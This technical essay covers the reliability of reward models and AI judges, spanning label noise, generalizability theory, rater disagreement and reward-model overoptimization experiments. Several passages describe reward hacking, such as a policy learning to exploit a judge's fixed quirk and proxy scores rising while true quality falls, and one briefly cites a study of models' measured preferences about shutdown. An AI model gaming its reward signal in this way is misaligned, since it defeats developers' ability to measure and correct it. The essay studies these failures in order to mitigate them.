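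Label noise makes the guaranteed limit on best-of-n stricter than it needs to be. For a reward model with a true squared correlation of 0.8, the limit would fall from 53 to 12 if one expert judged each answer, to 24 if three experts' judgments were averaged, and to about 30 with five. Spearman's correction avoids this drop if the errors in the labels are unrelated to the errors in the reward model.

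### Human agreement is not a ceiling

Uto's essay simulation showed that a model can exceed the level of human agreement, which researchers often treat as its upper limit. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write scoring criteria for each research question, and scores based on those criteria picked the preferred report in 65.7% of test pairs. They call the experts' 71.4% agreement a "practical upper bound" and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

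But a perfect predictor of the true score has no noise of its own, so it correlates with one expert's impressions at $\sqrt{\rho}$. At a reliability of 0.62, the predictor would match 79% of that expert's choices, by the accuracy formula for the normal model.

The argument doesn't depend on normal distributions. For any pair, let $s$ be the share of raters who prefer the more popular answer minus the share who prefer the other. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability $(1+s^2)/2$. A predictor that always picks the popular answer matches one rater with probability $(1+s)/2$, which is at least as high because $s$ lies between 0 and 1. An agreement of 71.4% means that $s^2$ averages 0.428. The average of $s$ is therefore between 0.428 and $\sqrt{0.428}$, so the ceiling on accuracy against single-rater labels is between 71.4% and 82.7%. It equals 71.4% only if raters are either unanimous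 or evenly divided on every pair. The designers' votes don't fit that pattern, because they split 4–1 on 36% of pairs and the pattern would have produced such splits on about 27%.

For majority labels the ceiling is higher, because a majority is less noisy than one person. The following figures come from averaging the chance of a correct majority over all pairs in the normal model:

| Material | Two raters agree | Perfect predictor matches one rater | Matches a majority of three | Matches a majority of five |
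|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 71% | 79% | 85% | 87% |
| Graphic designs | 58% | 66% | 72% | 76% |

Lv and colleagues used majority labels from at least three experts, so the relevant ceiling is about 85%. Their model matched 65.7% of these labels, which puts it about 19 points below the ceiling rather than 6. In the normal model, that match rate implies a correlation of only about 0.5 with the experts' true scores. Their model could therefore improve a lot before ambiguous pairs become the main obstacle.

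Zhu and colleagues make a different mistake in their first ceiling, 74.1%. They describe it as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but their formula counts the designer's own vote in the majority. Five people flipping coins would score 69% by that formula. Comparing each designer with the other four, and counting ties as half, lowers the ceiling to 60%. Their second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes that a perfect model would get every 4–1 and 5–0 majority right and do no better than chance on 3–2 splits. In the normal model, a perfect predictor would match 87% of the clearer majorities and 63% of the 3–2 splits. The first assumption is therefore too high and the second too low. These errors nearly cancel, so 76.7% is close to the 76% that the normal model gives.

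The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on these votes reached 61.1% accuracy. The normal model predicts the same accuracy, 61%, for another designer judged against a majority of five, so the trained model is about as good as a single designer but still far from the ceiling.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) also shows, by simulation, that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated noisy annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training examples, and a simple model learned from the combined labels. On new examples, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with an annotator averaged about 0.35. The two annotators followed the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling twice. Test–retest consistency therefore isn't a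 ceiling on model performance either.

Richie and colleagues then varied the noise, made the annotators differ, and hid from the model some of the information that annotators used. The model still agreed with the annotators better than they agreed with each other in 46 of 54 settings. In seven of the eight exceptions, the researchers had deliberately made the model's own answers random. The eighth combined very consistent annotators with a model that lacked an important variable. Low agreement between annotators went with low model performance, which may be why people believe that agreement sets a ceiling on performance.

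For the same reason, accuracy against noisy labels tends to underestimate true accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves, under its assumptions, that accuracy against pooled human labels is a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. The bound can fail when the model shares the annotators' mistakes, such as favoring long answers.

### How label noise reaches a reward model

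Annotators' independent errors largely cancel when a reward model pools many labels, but they still shrink the learned scores. Khorasani and colleagues model an annotator's impression of an answer as its reward plus random noise of scale $q$. With a suitable noise distribution, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the reward gap divided by $q$, so they determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise. If annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 1 point. If their noise doubles, they choose it 62% of the time, and the learned gap falls to half a point. The better answer still scores higher, so with enough data best-of-n picks the same answer.

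Reinforcement learning is more sensitive because it responds to the size of the gap between the answers' rewards. When annotators find a prompt confusing, these gaps shrink, and training with a fixed KL penalty optimizes the answers to that prompt less. Two prompts whose answers differ equally in quality can therefore receive different amounts of optimization.

Collecting more labels reduces the random error in a reward model, but it also makes the model more precisely reproduce any bias that annotators share. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and annotators choose the longer one 55% of the time. With 100 such comparisons, the reward model could easily miss this preference, since the standard error is 5 percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a percentage point, and the model reliably learns a reward bonus of about 0.2 points for the extra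 length.

Biases that differ between annotators partly cancel out. When Richie and colleagues gave their two annotators different thresholds, the model learned a threshold in between, so it was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. However, a threshold between two biased ones isn't necessarily correct.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

All of this assumes that annotators have a preference and report it with some error. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often have no existing preference to report. It draws on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Converse attributed this to many people answering without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.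 In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably sound, and worry more about judgments of harm, neutrality or appropriateness.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases where someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions describe the causes of large inconsistencies. They can't be used to estimate what share of all labels has no preference behind it, because the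 44 cases exclude consistent ratings.

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of paraphrased prompts, and 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Carelessness may explain some of this, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

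If inconsistent annotators were merely noisy, removing them would leave the average about where it was. Instead, the more consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. (Ghafouri and colleagues' summary gives the 13 points as the effect of filtering. Since it is the difference between two halves, removing one half would move the overall average by roughly half as much.)

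This is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but weaker evidence that the consistent annotators are right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could produce part of the relationship. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistent ratings aren't necessarily valid. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can repeat their ratings perfectly even if neither is measuring what the developer had in mind. Retesting can't reveal this, so they recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

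Non-attitudes do limited harm if the answers are random, because they lower reliability and average out like other noise. Answers that depend on the question's wording do more harm. If every annotator sees the same wording, its effect repeats across annotators, and a study that varies only the annotators will count that effect as part of the true score.

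## Which raters, judges and wordings the error comes from

To measure the error that comes from wording, a study has to vary the wording as well as the annotators. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, extends classical test theory to studies that vary several conditions at once. It estimates how much error comes from each condition, which helps a developer decide what to average over.

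### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose several AI judges score the same answers, and each judge uses several wordings of the scoring instructions. The wordings are paraphrases, so the criteria stay the same. If every judge scores every answer under every wording, the score that answer $a$ gets from judge $j$ under wording $w$ splits into

$$X_{ajw} = \mu + \nu_a + \nu_j + \nu_w + \nu_{aj} + \nu_{aw} + \nu_{jw} + \nu_{ajw}$$

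Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\nu_a$ is how far the answer's average, over all acceptable judges and wordings, lies above it. A lenient judge has a positive $\nu_j$, and a wording that raises every score has a positive $\nu_w$. The term $\nu_{aj}$ is how much judge $j$ favours this answer beyond its general leniency. For example, a judge that tends to score bullet points highly would have a positive $\nu_{aj}$ for answers that use them. The terms $\nu_{aw}$ and $\nu_{jw}$ are the same kind of effect for answer and wording, and for judge and wording. The remainder, including randomness between runs, is $\nu_{ajw}$. The variance of each term is called its variance component.

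A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates the components. Here is a very small one, with two judges and one wording:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5 |

Judge B is 2 points stricter on average. If that were the only difference, B's scores would be 2, 4 and 6, so the judges also disagree about answers 2 and 3. Analysis of variance condenses the table into three mean squares (sums of squared deviations, each divided by the number of independent comparisons behind it). They are 6.5 for answers, 6 for judges and 0.5 for the leftovers. The leftover variance is therefore 0.5. The mean square for answers contains twice the answer variance plus the leftover variance, so the answer variance is (6.5 − 0.5)/2, or 3. By the same logic, the judge variance is (6 − 0.5)/3, or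 1.83. (Six scores are far too few for a real estimate.)

Whether strictness counts as error depends on the decision. Best-of-n only ranks the answers, and if one judge scores them all, its strictness cancels. The error in such relative decisions comes only from terms that involve the answer:

$$\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{aj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{aw}^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{ajw}^2}{n_j n_w}$$

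for an average over $n_j$ judges and $n_w$ wordings. An absolute decision, such as releasing only answers that score above 7, also suffers from strictness:

$$\sigma_{\text{abs}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{rel}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{jw}^2}{n_j n_w}$$

Each kind of error has its own reliability coefficient:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{\text{abs}}^2}$$

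Test theorists call the first the generalizability coefficient ($E\rho^2$) and the second the dependability coefficient ($\Phi$). In the small example, one judge has an $E\rho^2$ of 3/3.5, or 0.86, but a $\Phi$ of 3/5.33, or 0.56. The dependability coefficient is the relevant one for best-of-n if different judges score different candidates.

The components describe a population of judges, so they don't identify which judge is too strict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes a companion method for that, many-facet Rasch measurement, which separates each rater's severity from the difficulty of the task.

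### When more wordings stop helping

A decision study, or D-study, uses the components estimated in a G-study to predict the reliability of untried designs, by putting other values of $n_j$ and $n_w$ into the formulas. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated data, in which three AI judges score 120 language learners' requests for a deadline extension, using four wordings and five runs of each combination. The answer variance is 1.089. For a single run, the error components are 0.154 for answer-by-judge, 0.052 for answer-by-wording and 0.180 for the remaining error.

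Putting these values into the formula for $E\rho^2$, with one run per combination, gives:

| Judges | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 4 wordings | 16 wordings | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With one judge, adding wordings reduces every error term except the answer-by-judge term, so reliability can't exceed 1.089/(1.089 + 0.154), or 0.876. Using two judges with two wordings each gives a reliability of 0.880 and takes four calls per answer. Using three judges with one wording is as reliable as using one judge with sixteen wordings.

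Running one judge five times with one wording helps even less, raising reliability from 0.74 to 0.78. The agreement among those five runs is about 0.93, and this is the figure researchers most often publish. It is higher than the reliability because errors specific to the judge and the wording repeat in every run, so they count as true score.

The estimates for judges are rough because there are only three judges. The variance in their strictness is estimated at 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 4.1.

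### How much judges disagree

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found this kind of ceiling in real benchmark scores. A benchmark measures AI systems instead of single answers, so here a researcher can easily add more questions. With one judge, reliability approaches $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2)$ as the number of questions grows, where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance from individual judges favouring particular systems. Nine judges scored 42 systems from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, the ceiling was 0.60, so a single judge would never reach 0.80, a common target, however many questions it scored.

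The ceiling depends on which judges count as acceptable. Three of the nine were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge served through a different provider. Removing them raised the MT-Bench ceiling to 0.798 and the other three question sets' ceilings above 0.80. The scoring instructions also affect the ceiling. With the same eight judges, MT-Bench's own instructions, which include a 1–10 scale and some reference answers, raised its ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80. Close to a ceiling, each extra question adds very little reliability. Under those instructions, two judges with 30 questions each reach a reliability of 0.75, which takes one judge 77 questions. Three judges reach 0.78, which takes one judge 209.

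When the judges compared each system's answer with a fixed competitor's instead of scoring it, the ceiling rose to 0.986. That test had only 11 systems, some much better than others, but even without the oldest models the ceiling was at least 0.95. However, comparisons introduced another error, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the variance in scores on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems give unsafe answers, by source. Three judges rated 141 answers under five wordings. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement about particular answers for 16.7%, and wording for under 0.5%.

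These are shares of the variance in the benchmark's average score. Averaging over 141 answers reduced the variance from judges' disagreement about particular answers, but not the variance from their differences in strictness. In a single score, the variance from disagreement must therefore be about 54 times that from strictness (141 × 16.7/43.8). Strictness is the larger concern when comparing whole systems on this benchmark, but not when choosing between two answers, where disagreement matters more.

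Wording seems harmless in Messing's figures, but the way it interacts with the judge contributed another 12.4%. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found the same pattern in over a million scores from four judges, nine prompting strategies and 27 languages. The judge explained 8.7% of the variance, the strategy 1.2% and their interaction 5.6%. Writing the instructions in the language of the text raised one judge's average by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32. (Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, so there was little real difference in quality for judges to find.)

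Running the same judge again reveals little of this error. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rate emotional-support conversations on ten-point scales. Their measure of noise was 0.095 between two runs of one judge and 1.439 between judges. The two were almost uncorrelated over 2,565 comparisons, so a judge's consistency on a conversation was no sign that other judges would agree with it. Repeat requests may also fail to produce new ratings. In Anand's study, 99.8% of them at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

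The largest instrument effect comes from research on AI systems' own preferences. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or receiving criticism. Each question came in five formats, including forced choices and requests to name an exchange rate. For the five models with complete data, Hung separated each model's preferences into a part that stayed the same across formats and a part that changed with them. The stable part made up 12.4% of the variance between models, and the changing part 87.6%. Some of the 87.6% is an artefact of estimation, since simulated data with no format effect still gave an average of 27.8% for the changing part. However, none of the 200 simulations exceeded 44.2%.

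With five formats and five repeats, the reliability of a model's preferences was 0.35. Hung's components imply that unlimited repeats would raise it only to about 0.42, whereas about 38 formats would raise it to 0.80. That projection is rough because the five formats weren't independent samples. Results from forced choices and from the models' predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.99. Reliability was 0.89 for preferences about human oversight, but four outcomes, including deletion of a model's weights, showed no stable differences between models.

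### Optimizing against one judge

In a study of a single judge, the true score includes that judge's quirks as well as quality, so a developer who optimizes against that judge with one wording rewards both.

Kishore's variance components show how large the effect could be. If a developer averages many runs of one judge under one wording, the run-to-run noise disappears and the scores have a variance of 1.367, of which 1.089 comes from differences that hold across judges and wordings. In the normal model, raising this judge's score by 1 point therefore raises the average over all acceptable judges and wordings by only 0.80 points. Rescoring the chosen answers with a new judge and a new wording would reveal this shortfall, but rescoring them with the same judge would still show the full 1-point gain.

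A language model can learn to exploit a fixed quirk, whereas noise that changes on every run only slows its progress. For example, if a judge gives an extra point to answers that begin by restating the question, reinforcement learning can make every answer begin that way. Such openings may be rare in the base policy's answers, which the G-study used, so the quirk would add almost nothing to $\sigma_{aj}^2$ before training. A small answer-by-judge component therefore does not rule out a turning point.

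Messing calculated how much a developer could gain by exploiting measurement noise on Chatbot Arena, which computes Elo ratings from people's votes on pairs of anonymous answers. One developer had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 there and published the best score. If the variants were equally good, noise alone would give the best of 27 an expected advantage of 45 Elo points under human voting, and 56 if one AI judge with one wording replaced the voters. Using either three judges or five wordings reduced the 56 points to 46, and using both reduced them to 32.

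Messing projects a sharper contrast with more data. At 3,464 votes per model, the projected advantage is 10 points under human voting, 41 with the single judge and 7 with the averaged judges. Extra votes average out the voters' noise but don't reduce the judge's error. The figures may exaggerate the danger of a fixed judge, since the largest part of the exploitable AI noise comes from differences between judges' average scores. Those differences help a developer who can choose the judge, but they cancel if one judge scores every variant. But the calculation covers only selection among finished models, and training against a judge could find quirks that selection would miss.

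Averaging can improve validity as well as reliability. In Messing's data, averaging three judges and five wordings raised agreement with individual human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly. Because reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward, it can use one judge drawn at random for each prompt instead of the whole panel. This rewards the same answers on average, with more noise.

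The panel should include judges from different model families, though, because judges from one family share biases that averaging doesn't remove. Anand found that open-weight judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

Even a diverse panel can share a bias. Kishore built one into the simulated AI scores by making them rise 0.23 points more than human scores for each standard deviation of answer length. The averaged AI scores still had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with answer length.

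### Disagreement as error or as a difference in values

An AI judge's bias towards bullet points and disagreement between human raters both fall under the same variance component. Few people would want to keep the bias, but some of the disagreement may be worth keeping, and researchers dispute whether to average it away.

The case for averaging ratings is that a reward model usually gives each answer one score for everybody. If the system doesn't know who is asking, the average rating predicts a randomly chosen person's rating with the smallest squared error. Much of the disagreement between raters also doesn't last, since raters in earlier retests changed their minds within days. Most datasets contain only one rating of an answer by each person, so a developer can't separate lasting disagreement from momentary noise. A developer who treats all disagreement as differences in values will fit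 the reward model to noise.

But averaging ratings can hide what people want. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want blunt medical advice and half want gentle advice. Each half rates its preferred style 9 and the other 3, so both styles average 6. A hedged answer that everyone rates 6.5 gets the highest average, although nobody likes it best and a chatbot that gave each user their preferred style would score 9 every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews evidence that annotators' beliefs and identities affect which texts they label toxic, and that on subjective tasks, models that preserve individual annotators' views can outperform models trained on majority votes.

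A reward model can also represent disagreement without identifying who disagrees. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a model to predict both the average reward of an answer and its spread. Comparisons determine only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise, so the method adds labels for whether an answer exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. On simulated data with five votes per comparison, it recovered both the averages and the spreads better than the alternatives.

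Asking the same people again can separate noise from lasting disagreement between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues' *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes splitting annotation variance into artefacts, estimated from people's inconsistencies, and preferences that differ between people but stay consistent within each person. In Kishore's simulated human ratings, for example, the answer variance is 0.87, and the rater-by-answer variance, including noise, is 0.39. If each rater's repeated ratings correlated at 0.85, noise would account for 0.19 of the 0.39 and lasting disagreement for the other 0.20. The noise is error on either view, so only the lasting disagreement is in dispute.

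Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models lasting differences between raters directly. Raj's method takes an existing reward model's score $r$ and predicts rater $i$'s rating as $\alpha_i r+\beta_i$. The offset $\beta_i$ allows for generous and strict raters, and the slope $\alpha_i$ for those who spread their ratings widely or bunch them together. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method shrinks each one towards the average over all raters. A rater's own estimate gets the weight

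$$\omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_i}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the true variance between raters and $V_i$ is the sampling variance of the estimate. This is a reliability coefficient, and the calculation is the same discount for noise that applies to a lucky high score.

On the PRISM chatbot ratings, the method reduced the typical prediction error for 1,394 raters from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale (8.58%). Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes by 0.74%. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting for differences in strictness, which already cancel when a rater compares two answers. The method improved predictions for about 72% of raters and worsened them for 28%. Raj warns that it pulls estimates for people with few ratings furthest toward the average, which could erase unusual views if under-represented groups supply fewer ratings.

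Raj attributes most of the variance in slopes to differences in values instead of rating noise. The evidence shows that slopes are stable, but a stable slope needn't reflect the rater's values. Someone who uses the whole scale has a steeper slope than someone who stays between 40 and 60, even if they like the same answers. The method also leaves every ranking unchanged as long as the slopes are positive. The preferred answer scored higher in 68.34% of pairs with or without individual calibration, and best-of-n would choose the same winners. The method therefore doesn't capture the disagreement in the chatbot example, where two groups rank the answers in opposite orders.

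Calibration can still affect reinforcement learning, which responds to the size of reward gaps. In one of Raj's tests, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed at KL divergences of 1.0 and above, while training on the calibrated reward did not. A slope below 1 has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, which could explain some of the difference.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward, for example by making them prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. This possibility fits neither side of the dispute, because if many raters work under the same conditions, the shift would be consistent and wouldn't average out, but it wouldn't be a considered preference.

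In the model, a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters in the altered state, who are more likely by $\delta$ to prefer one kind of answer. This raises the overall chance of preferring that kind by $f\delta$, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce the shift. If the state affects 20% of labels and raises the chance by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of 0.12. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the ideal reinforcement learning solution multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3.

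Shared working conditions also make the data less informative than their size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and ratings within a group correlate at 0.1, their ratings carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. All these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that it changes preference labels. Retesting raters under the same conditions wouldn't detect any such change, because it would affect both sets of labels. To detect it, a study would have to treat working conditions as another facet and compare the same raters' labels across different workloads or periods.

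Generalizability theory can't settle whether differences between raters count as error, because that depends on what the score is for. If one answer must serve everyone, those differences are error in predicting the average person's reaction. If the system can adapt to its user, the score measures how good an answer is for a particular person, and lasting disagreement between raters is part of the true score.

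### A coefficient that describes the answers

Researchers who have only one judge sometimes use a cheaper statistic. If the judge scores each answer against a checklist, they can measure how consistently the items on the checklist rank the answers. The usual coefficient for yes-or-no items is KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson, who published it in 1937:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{s^2}\right)$$

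Here $K$ is the number of items, $p_k$ is the share of answers that satisfy item $k$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether this coefficient measures the judge's reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored short answers to science questions against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so the coefficient did not show how reliable this judge was.

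The formula shows why even perfect verdicts score so low. The average answer satisfied about 55% of the items, so the sum in the numerator is about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 2.5. The variance of the total scores, $s^2$, was 4.7, which gives a coefficient of (10/9)(1 − 2.5/4.7), or 0.52. This calculation doesn't depend on a judge. If the answers differed only by chance, $s^2$ would also be about 2.5 and the coefficient would be zero.

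Zhu simulated this by changing how much the answers differed while holding the judge's error rate at 4.72% of verdicts, the rate measured for Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the answers alone moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck. If the errors had been independent but occurred at the same rates, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470. The real judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised the coefficient by making the scores look more consistent.

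Two kinds of study avoid the problem. One compares the judge with correct labels. In Zhu's data, the judge accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so its mistakes were almost all lenient. The other varies the judge or the wording, as the G-studies above do, so that their effects have separate variance components. Zhu simulated a judge that always gives the same score under the same wording. Its run-to-run reliability is 1, but its dependability averaged 0.87 in simulated studies with three wordings. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, since 5% of these studies gave less than 0.67 and another 5% more than 0.99.

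The ratio from either kind of study still depends on how much the answers in the sample differ. In Anand's pointwise scores for ten current frontier models, variation between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the total variation on three of the four question sets. Zhu therefore recommends reporting the spread of the answers beside any coefficient.

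## Experiments with a simulated true reward

A reliability study examines a reward model's scores before optimization. To find out whether true quality later falls, researchers have to measure it repeatedly during optimization, and human judgments are too noisy and expensive for this. They therefore replace the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold model, and define its scores as true quality.

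In the experiment, a language model first writes pairs of answers to many prompts. The gold model scores both answers, and the higher-scoring one is labeled as preferred. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, only on these labels, not on the gold scores. They then optimize a policy against the proxy and record both models' scores during optimization. The gold model is larger than the proxy because human preferences are presumably too complex for any reward model to reproduce exactly.

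Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs without any noise, and 10,000 of these were used as a test set. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

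### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measure optimization by $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. They found that the gain in gold score closely follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. They found these formulas by trial and error, but they did test the first one on new data. They settled on it after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, then ran best-of-n up to $n=60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

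The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero:

$$d^\star=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{KL}^\star=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R(d^\star)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The score peaks at a distance of $d=\alpha/2\beta$, which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score. The gain falls to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at $d^\star=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

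In the normal model, lower reliability reduces $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is zero. The true reward under best-of-n rises by about $1.3\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma_T$ per unit of $d$ and never turns down. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the gap between the proxy score's slope and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, and $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart.

Some invented values show how the peak depends on both:

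| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | KL divergence at the peak | n at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.56 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.56 | 12 | 0.31 |

Halving $\alpha$ corresponds to cutting reliability to a quarter. If $\beta$ stays the same, this makes the peak come earlier, because there is less gain to offset the growing losses. Reliability can therefore affect where the peak falls, but it can't determine it by itself, since the first two proxies have the same $\alpha$ and their peaks are more than a hundredfold apart in $n$.

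The real proxies provide some evidence that the two coefficients can vary separately. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. In the reinforcement learning formula, $\alpha$ is the gain at a KL divergence of 1, since $\log 1=0$. The fitted curves for proxies that differed a thousandfold in size therefore rose about equally at first and differed mainly in how soon the gold score turned down. For best-of-n, however, both coefficients changed with size.

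Retraining the proxy on fresh labels during optimization should delay the peak. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, trains a new proxy before each one, and finds the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ every time. If the distances add up, the total gain under reinforcement learning is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

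The peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. The $\alpha$ term is unchanged, so fresh labels don't help with ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues derived the formula without testing it and note that it must fail once the stages become short enough.

### What moved the peak and what did not

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. This is the reverse of the earlier example with rare bad outputs, where reinforcement learning peaked first. That example used the ideal solution, whereas a real training run also changes the policy in ways unrelated to reward, which adds to the KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked slightly later and higher.

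A KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it helped no more than stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

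More training data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data didn't help. After four passes over 2,000 comparisons, the average test loss was 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing. After a single pass over 8,000 comparisons, it was 0.655. The threshold may be specific to this setup, because other experiments at OpenAI had suggested that larger models need less data to do much better than chance.

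Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through a large model or plenty of data. If so, developers could judge a proxy's robustness without optimizing against it. The researchers call their evidence for this weak. It comes from plotting test loss against the gold score at $n=1{,}000$, which provides little evidence about larger $n$.

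A later experiment counts against using test loss to predict overoptimization, at least when the differences in loss are small. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Optimizing against the proxy with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower losses did. Test loss may still separate good proxies from bad ones when they differ greatly in size and training data.

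### How much optimization the data can support

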